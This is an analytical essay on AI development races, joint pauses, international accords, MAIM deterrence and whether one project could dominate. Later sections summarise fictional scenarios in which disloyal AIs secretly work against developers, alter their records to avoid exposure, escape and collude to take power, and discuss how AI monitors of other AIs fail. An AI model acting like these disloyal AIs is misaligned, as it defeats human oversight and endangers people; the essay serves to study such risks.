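Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The importance of skill is μ. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team can gain little by cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to that team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain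 equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

More teams make the race more dangerous because of the 1/n factor. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With more rivals, it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful. If μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose complete safety (s = 1), but five teams each choose s = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

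If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the winner's safety level is 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%.

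These formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

In this example, more teams, more enmity or more information either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising and present it in their summary as a general result, but their formulas give exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also make the race safer. With μ = 6, e = 0.5 and private knowledge, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only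 weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. The race is always at least as safe when teams have no information, even about their own capability, but it's hard to see how anyone could achieve that.

Today's developers know a lot about each other because they publish benchmark scores and outsiders can test their products. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied in November 2026. In the version of the model where teams know each other's capabilities, a near-tie between hostile teams is the worst case.

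The model counts only the winner's safety, but in a slow takeoff a project in third place could also lose control of a dangerous AI, which would make the number of teams matter more. The model also assumes that teams choose their precautions once and face no consequences for a bad choice except a disaster. Real companies release a new AI system every few months and can lose customers, staff or their legal right to operate after a smaller failure, which would make the number of teams matter less.

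Amodei believes that competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. In the model's terms, precautions would then add to a company's score instead of reducing it.

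There is evidence for both a race to the top and a race to the bottom on safety. When Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to it, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, according to Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The race to the top may work mainly for precautions that barely slow a company down, such as giving evaluators access, rather than for those that can make it lose its lead, such as a promise not to train.

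Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams to reduce their number and building trust to reduce enmity. They would split teams only in rare cases, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's abilities.

### Why a pause needs more than one project

If a company leads its nearest rival by two months and pauses for six, the rival catches up after two months and is four months ahead when the first company resumes. The pause delays the world's best AI by only two months. It removes one source of danger for half a year, but it also puts a company that chose not to pause in the lead.

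Anthropic argued in June 2026 that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner was. It proposed that several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would have to decide in advance what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if the other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

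Verification is the hardest part of a joint pause. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips and electricity that also have ordinary purposes. A developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead, so developers would be strongly tempted to cheat. Countries have verified other difficult agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but they needed decades to build the inspections and the trust.

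Nolan reports that some observers doubted Anthropic's motives because it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a week earlier. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused the company of trying to slow its rivals through regulation, which Anthropic denies. Its motives matter to whether it would keep its word, but they don't affect the argument that a pause by any one company achieves little.

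*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He warned that, because of legal obstacles, companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination. Altman thought companies didn't have to wait for an exemption from competition law before working on safety.

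ABC News describes three levels of international agreement that Amodei considers possible. Countries might most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting them to test models before release would be harder, and getting them to agree on a speed limit for self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Inspectors can check a missile cap by counting missiles, but a speed limit is harder to check because two developers with the same number of chips can progress at very different speeds.

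In November, Amodei proposed a more specific speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project of how much time such measures would gain:

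| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait after each improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. The delays are short partly because the company can keep using its older models for research. Lifland also estimates that postponing the main stage of training by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the real delay would be slightly longer.

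In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, so waits of 14 days each would total 84 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

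Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks developers can make the risk very small with the right choices. He considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to ten months, so American companies could slow down by only that much without losing the lead. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

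Even the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks would be enough are longer than most estimates of the American lead. His plan therefore also needs either Chinese cooperation or a way to slow China down, such as the chip controls he supports.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's name for AI). Mascellino lists the four layers of controls that companies should set up. First, they should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and prevent the models from entering other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor should check them again. Fourth, independent board members should oversee all of this.

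The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Zuckerberg was the main author, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), which may help explain why companies that disagree about a slowdown could all sign. The four layers address how carefully a company develops AI but do not limit how fast.

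Stan reports that Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. No Chinese companies signed it either, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and the other developers whose open-weight models are closest to the frontier. In the example with one careless site, the result depended almost entirely on whether that site took part. The accord originally had no timetable or penalties. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards due a month later.

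The United States and China have agreed to less. In September, they held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls their first AI dialogue. In nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promised further talks by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

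An incident channel would be useful after a containment failure. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could use it to explain that the attack wasn't deliberate. A quick warning could also help the other country find the same flaw in its own models. But the channel won't stop a company from taking risks or releasing a model, and Roytburg reports that China is promoting open-source AI around the world.

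### Whether a single project would be safer

The arithmetic and the racing model both seem to favour a single project. Merging five projects that each have a 5% yearly risk of failure would raise the overall yearly risk only if the merged project were more than four times as risky as each of them had been. The merged project would also have no rival, so it would gain nothing by cutting precautions to win a race. It could spend five companies' security budgets on protecting one model.

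A monopoly could still be careless if its leaders wanted quick profits or a military advantage, or were wrong about what their AI would do. If they approved an unsafe training method, every copy of the world's most advanced AI would have the same fault. Having several projects provides some protection against such mistakes. Researchers at one company can test another's claims, employees who object to a decision can work elsewhere, and a government that sees one developer take a precaution can ask the rest why they don't. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a competitor, which they could not have done if one organisation had controlled all the chips.

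Having competitors doesn't guarantee that a company will heed safety warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before serious incidents. Critics of competition can argue that OpenAI was hurrying because it had rivals, while critics of monopoly can reply that if this had happened in a secret national project, the public might never have learned about the warnings. A government could appoint independent inspectors for a single project, but they would have no similar organisation to compare it with and might answer to the same leaders.

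Other projects can also act as a fallback. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. If one company lost control of its model, the others could help find its copies, repair the systems they attacked and continue useful research. A single project would have no equally capable AI to call on unless it had deliberately kept a separate one.

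The value of the fallback depends on how often the other projects could contain a failure. Suppose a single project has a 5% chance of failing each year, and nobody could contain the failure. For five independent projects with the same 5% risk each to be as safe overall, the others would need to contain about four in five failures. Defenders might easily handle a stolen model used by a few criminals, but they might not be able to contain an AI that can copy itself faster than anyone can find the copies. The calculation also assumes that the remaining AIs stay under human control and don't collude with the one that escaped.

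A single project also concentrates power in whoever controls it. Merging the projects of hostile governments could reduce that danger by giving each government a veto, but it would require trust they currently lack. A merger of American companies alone would be easier to arrange, but it would leave China racing against a larger opponent, and the two sides might remain just as hostile.

Shared safety methods also complicate the case for several projects. If Anthropic publishes a good method and its competitors adopt it, they become safer, as Amodei hopes, but they also take on any fault in it that nobody has noticed. The projects meant as fallbacks could then fail at the same time.

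## Whether one project or system could still dominate

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to gain such an advantage, even though he accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He was arguing against the view that no project will be able to dominate if several improve their AI at once. On that view, no project is likely to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and if one did edge ahead, the others would be only slightly weaker and could join forces against it.

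Kokotajlo worried that an AI with goals of its own might conquer the world from inside the leading project. He wasn't predicting that a company's managers would do so. He also thought that a project in control of its AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI development instead of taking over.

### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo rates states at war on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state took over the world, because none got 30 years ahead of the other leading states.

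If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, those 30 years would shrink to between three years and about four months. Technology companies often lead their rivals by that long, so an ordinary lead today could be enough for dominance if it lasted into the period of fast progress.

A project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project either publishes its discoveries for everyone to use or hoards them. Suppose the world has published 1,000 discoveries, the leader has 100 secret ones, and ten rivals each have 50 secrets of their own. The rivals have five times as many secrets in total, but each can use only 1,050 discoveries, while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more discoveries make new ones faster, the leader's hoard also grows faster than any rival's.

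Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies becoming secretive early in takeoff. The best of them starts a year ahead, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but his own speed-ups give only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution for a six-month lead to match the 30 years he considers sufficient to dominate.

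The historical premise is also open to question. One reader pointed out that if the Germany of 1939 had fought the world of 1910, its tanks would soon have stopped because that world couldn't have supplied the fuel and steel it needed. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. The reader also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, where most of the defenders' serious weapons dated from a war that ended in 1989. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority and still failed politically, so a 30-year lead may not give the winner lasting control, even if it wins battles.

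### Trade, leaks and coalitions

A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the money it could earn from them. Critics argued that rivals would sell their technology, reinvest the profits and overtake it. Kokotajlo answered that rich backers can support a project for years, as Google's parent company did with DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year. But if the economy grows extremely fast, today's rich backers may not stay rich relative to everyone else. If world output doubled every six months, a fortune that stayed the same size would fall to a sixteenth of its former share of the economy in two years.

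Companies now avoid much of this problem by selling an AI's answers and keeping the model, although rivals can use those answers to distil some of the model's abilities. A government could also tax the whole AI industry and spend the money on a secret project, which would benefit from the industry's growth without contributing to it.

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the speed of research, because spies would still have to infiltrate human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought one company could guard its secrets better than a national economy could.

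The comparison with the bomb underrates theft, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and factories before they could use the stolen designs, whereas a stolen model is ready to run. *Against racing to AGI* reported in 2025 that experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. A company at level 5 can withstand the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states, and the companies couldn't get there with a few months of quick fixes. As long as such theft remains possible, it is hard to stay many generations ahead of a state with plenty of chips.

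Followers can also combine. Suppose the leader has 30% of the world's AI chips and four rivals have 15% each. Two rivals together would only match the leader, but three would have 45%. But they would have to share their best models, and a larger group has more people who might leak secrets to the leader. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form than trade embargoes, because AI research depended on a few talented people talking to each other. That argument is weaker now that research depends so heavily on chips, which projects can pool. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

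Weaker powers don't always unite against the strongest one. When Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztecs, many thousands of their local enemies fought on his side. A country with no frontier AI might likewise prefer making a deal with the leader to joining an alliance against it that could lose.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in his argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. His argument required the leader to stay 0.3 to 3 years ahead through several years of takeoff, but he had shown only that the leader's hoard of ideas would tend to grow. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

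The lead in time would hold steady if every project relied entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo thinks it more realistic that the leader makes perhaps 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars in a race. The distance between them grows slightly, but the second car covers it in much less time.

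Suppose that before takeoff a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 extra ones, which puts it a year ahead. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 900 public ideas a year and 100 of its own, while the follower gains only the 900 public ones:

| Time | Leader's extra ideas | Time the follower needs to gain as many |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 100 | 12 months |
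| Just after it | 100 | 1.3 months |
| One year later | 200 | 2.7 months |
| Five years later | 600 | 8 months |

The example favours the leader because the follower never discovers anything, yet the leader still hasn't regained its one-year lead after five years. If a lead of 30 years was once enough for dominance, that meant 3,000 ideas at the old pace, or about three years' worth at the new pace. The speed-up therefore doesn't turn 100 extra ideas into a decisive advantage, and the leader would need 29 years to collect the rest. One reader asked whether dominance should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might.

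The result is very different if one project does more of the research. If the leader produced 30% of all new ideas and research sped up 100-fold, its hoard would grow by 3,000 ideas a year and reach the required size in less than a year. With the same share and a tenfold speed-up, this would take almost ten years. In the review, Kokotajlo guesses that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. On these numbers, he would be right only if progress were very fast or the company's share kept growing.

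Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be enough for dominance during a takeoff and that leads of that length are common, but he no longer believes that such a lead would probably last. He concluded that the more distributed a takeoff is, the more an automatic force works against dominance. Even so, he thought dominance was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research.

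Christiano, whose view Kokotajlo had set out to challenge, agreed that a major state could pull ahead and win a war easily, but they disagreed about companies. Another reader noted that an AI project spending a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to become comparable with the whole. Kokotajlo replied, without having checked the numbers, that Cortés had started with an even smaller fraction of Mexico's resources. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI has taken over the company.

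Current gaps between AI developers give his argument mixed support. The best Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to ten months, which is within his range of 0.3 to 3 years. But that lag would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress only if progress were about 36 to 90 times as fast as it was then, and if the lag didn't shrink as progress sped up. The best released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied in November 2026, so neither company has much of a lead over the other to preserve.

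### How a lead could become power

The owner of a better AI can dominate others only by using it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists possible military uses, including new weapons of mass destruction, coordinated drone swarms, better missile defences and systems that make an enemy's battlefield information unreliable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

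Several modern states could destroy an attacker's cities with nuclear weapons, whereas the Aztecs had no way to strike Spain when it invaded. A leader in AI that wanted to dominate a nuclear power would first have to overcome its ability to retaliate. Suppose the rival can launch 300 warheads and the leader's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all is only 5%. It rises to 74% if the defences are 99.9% reliable against each warhead, and reaching 95% would require about 99.98%. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That might work, but the rival would see the factories going up and could build more missiles or attack early.

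Cyber operations need no new factories, so a leader could use an advantage in software almost at once. It might disable a rival's missile controls or the data centres where the rival trains its AI. Disabling the data centres could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one without a conventional war. Attacking missile controls is much riskier, because the attacker can't fully test the attack in advance and a partial failure could provoke the launch it was meant to prevent.

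A leader could also dominate by outgrowing everyone else. One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested half of world output as an upper limit on what an AI would need to conquer the world by brute force. If a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 30% a year while the rest grows by 3%, it reaches half in just under five years. A company that starts with 0.1% would need about 30 years at the same rates. Dominance through economic growth is therefore much more plausible for the United States or China than for a single company, and other governments would have years to respond with tariffs, taxes or nationalisation.

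Controlling compute holds followers back. Leading companies can buy up chips, and states can restrict exports, as the United States does. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Blocking chips could give the leader enough time for one of the other routes to succeed, though it wouldn't defeat a rival's army.

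Some supporters of an American lead hope to avoid a war. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly winning, then promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a ban on further proliferation. The deal would still depend on the threat of dominance, since China would accept only because it expected to lose.

*Against racing to AGI* questions the common idea that crossing a single threshold would let an AI's owner dominate everyone with weaker AI. If progress comes in small steps, an actor at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The leader would need to open a gap of many levels, which is possible only if its advantage grows as its AI improves. It would also have to stay in control of AI that was advancing very quickly, because a country that won the race but lost control of its AI would gain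 no strategic advantage.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects a rival to become unstoppable has good reason to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making this threat explicit and predictable, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, if all else failed, bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from making the attempt.

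MAIM's name alludes to mutually assured destruction, but the two work differently. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so each side needs weapons that would survive it and has to know who launched it. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage a project before the superintelligence exists, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is very vulnerable to this kind of attack. Its data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories also have poor security. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want states to discuss in advance which activities would provoke which responses, and to accept inspections of what data centres are doing. They also advise against fortifying data centres in ways that a rival would see as a drastic escalation.

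Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt there would be much dominance to deter, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could quickly turn a gap of months into an enormous one. The two sides disagree about whether a lead grows during self-improvement, which depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

Speed is also a problem for deterrence. David Abecassis argues that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If they are right, MAIM suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one, because spies and officials would have time to notice what was happening and issue warnings.

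But a slow takeoff also makes it harder to decide when to carry out the threat. The clearest red line in the proposal is a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation of AI without human help. Companies are approaching that point gradually. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research by September 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell whether the figure had reached 80% or 100%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because no single step towards automated research is as visible as a power grid going down.

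Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, object that a state that abandons its AI programme is certain to lose it, while one that continues loses it only if its rivals' sabotage succeeds. If sabotage succeeded 60% of the time, for example, a state that cared only about its programme should continue, since it would keep a 40% chance of winning and risk nothing it wouldn't have given up anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would at least force the state to spend heavily on protection and encourage it to use less dangerous research methods. If it still pressed on, rivals would know its intentions and could escalate further. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the threat has to include consequences beyond the loss of the AI programme, most obviously war.

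Rehman and colleagues also worry about attacks based on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warns that sudden advances could take states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the basic temptation to attack, but it is harder to say whether a declared policy of sabotage would make a mistaken attack less likely, by improving communication, or more likely, by making sabotage seem acceptable.

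Bombing data centres would not destroy what researchers had learned. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips would keep improving, and developers could eventually train frontier models across many smaller sites. Deterrence would then slow AI development for a while without stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept this, but hope to gain some years in which states can agree on something easier to verify.

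MAIM covers only rivalry between states. It would do little to prevent one American company from overtaking another, because companies can't threaten to bomb each other's data centres. The balance between projects within a country depends on its government, which could break up a dominant company or take it over.

### Why a race might lead to war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might launch a limited strike, with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, rather than wait for the project to succeed.

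The paper describes three conditions under which a race might not lead to war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument assumes that it does. The project might stay secret, but it would be too large to hide. Or the rival might think it could win the race, which requires a close contest that the first state could lose. A state that raced and avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI, and then prevent the few people in charge of it from dismantling democracy at home.

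Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is least convincing for a slow takeoff. They think superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if military capability increased suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. By their own account, then, a slow takeoff may give no one a decisive advantage. States might still believe it would, and leaders act on what they expect. A decade of steady AI progress would give a nervous government many occasions to conclude that it was about to fall irreversibly behind.

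*Against racing to AGI* expresses the choice as a game between two states. The numbers are only rankings of how good each outcome is for the state that is choosing:

| State's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after counting the extra risk of catastrophe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, after also doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 1 |

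In the first two versions of racing, a state does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both states would be better off if both held back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last version, but this is a weak result because racing is still never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races.

If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 3, perhaps because the rival would sabotage the project, a state should hold back whenever it thought the rival was more likely than not to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will.

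Inspections could provide the necessary trust. Katzke and Futerman think inspections would work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when they imagined a state project separate from the economy. The companies now automating their research also sell AI to the public, and they use the same data centres for both.

### Rival AI systems as checks on each other

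If people lose control of the leading AIs, the AIs could compete for dominance. Having several AIs might protect people, since one that wanted to keep its rivals weak would have a reason to expose them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a fictional story about three American companies that are only a month apart in AI development at the start of 2027. One company's AI secretly works against its developers, while another's is mostly trustworthy. The government has them test each other, and the trustworthy AI finds strong signs that the other is disloyal. But the disloyal AI has already altered its records, and it casts enough suspicion on its accuser that human experts can't be sure which to believe.

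The story's author lists advantages for both honest and disloyal AIs. An honest AI doesn't have to maintain a false account of itself, and people who trust it will give it more chips. A disloyal AI can break the law, cause harm and act without asking permission. With more companies at the frontier, AIs will vary more, which raises the chance that at least one is trustworthy and also the chance that at least one is not. Which kind would win depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence.

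AIs can't reliably check each other if they all make the same mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when similar AI agents fail together, people may mistake their agreement for confirmation. Suppose AIs from five companies review a new model, and each misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If half of each reviewer's errors come from a blind spot they all share, all five miss it about 5% of the time. Their five approvals would look like overwhelming evidence but would be only about twice as reliable as one.

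Collusion is a different danger because it requires the AIs to recognise a common interest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in one of the two endings of its fictional scenario. The scenario, written with advice from more than 100 people, is a best guess at one possible future, so it illustrates how collusion could happen but is not evidence that it will.

In this ending, the leading American AI secretly serves its own goals. Only the Chinese AI realises this, because it would do the same in its rival's position. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each then tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments hurry to give their AI control of factories and arms. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1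 will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs, though people believe it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

In *AI 2027*, a single system comes to dominate even with two rival AIs, because they jointly create a successor. Each prefers a guaranteed share to a war it might lose. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein left bargaining out of their model partly because the AIs would have reasons to lie to each other. The scenario avoids this problem by having both AIs design the successor and check each other's work.

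*AI 2027 Response* casts doubt on whether two AIs could merge their values in a new system. A model's values are fused with its whole architecture, so neither AI may know how to extract its own values and build them in reliably. The two might prefer to fight, or to agree on a lottery that eliminated one of them. A lottery can appeal to both because it avoids the destruction of a war. If one AI had a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy half of everything it wanted, the war would be worth 30% of the total to it, while a lottery with the same odds would be worth 60%. But the loser would have to let itself be destroyed, so the lottery would need enforcement just as much as the merger would.

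The 2026 story about three American companies reaches a similar settlement through different events. A disloyal American AI escapes and allies with a disloyal Chinese one. They threaten war, and the trustworthy AI agrees to let them have three quarters of space in return for leaving Earth alone. A new AI, again called Consensus-1, enforces the agreement. The author was surprised by how closely the result resembled the other ending of *AI 2027*, and admitted that this might reflect a lack of imagination. The two stories come from the same group, so their agreement adds little evidence. They do show why each AI in a deal would need a way to stop the other from breaking its promise once it becomes stronger.

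### Harm from competition without a winner

People could lose control even if no project or AI ever dominates and the AIs don't conspire. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how this could happen, using fictional stories about a "production web". In these stories, companies begin to use AI tools that can do most of a manager's job. Those that automate make decisions faster and take business from those that don't, so nearly all of them automate. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, in materials, construction, energy and precision manufacturing, until they can operate as a group without any human-run business.

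At first people benefit, because the companies produce plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can no longer follow what is happening, and courts see no harm while prices keep falling. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on those companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. Industry gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

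Critch varies the details of his scenario to show how little they matter. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, some banks automate too, and regulators demand more detailed reports. The outcome stays the same because whoever hands over more control gains a competitive advantage, regardless of who does it first. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, repairing or shutting down one AI company might achieve little, since another would take its place. He thinks this can happen in both slow and fast takeoffs.

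AIs that each faithfully serve their own company's owners can together destroy things those owners need to stay alive. Suppose 100 companies can each adopt a process that earns the company 2 but causes pollution that costs every company 0.1. Each company gains 1.9 by adopting it, whatever the others do, so an AI that looked after only its own company would recommend it. If all 100 adopt it, each earns 2 and loses 10, leaving every company worse off by 8.

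But AIs that good at business could also help the 100 owners negotiate a limit on pollution and detect anyone who broke it, so competition needn't end as it does in Critch's stories. He argues for making individual AIs care about human survival and for reducing the competitive pressure on everyone. Reducing that pressure needs wide participation. In one of his stories, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence.
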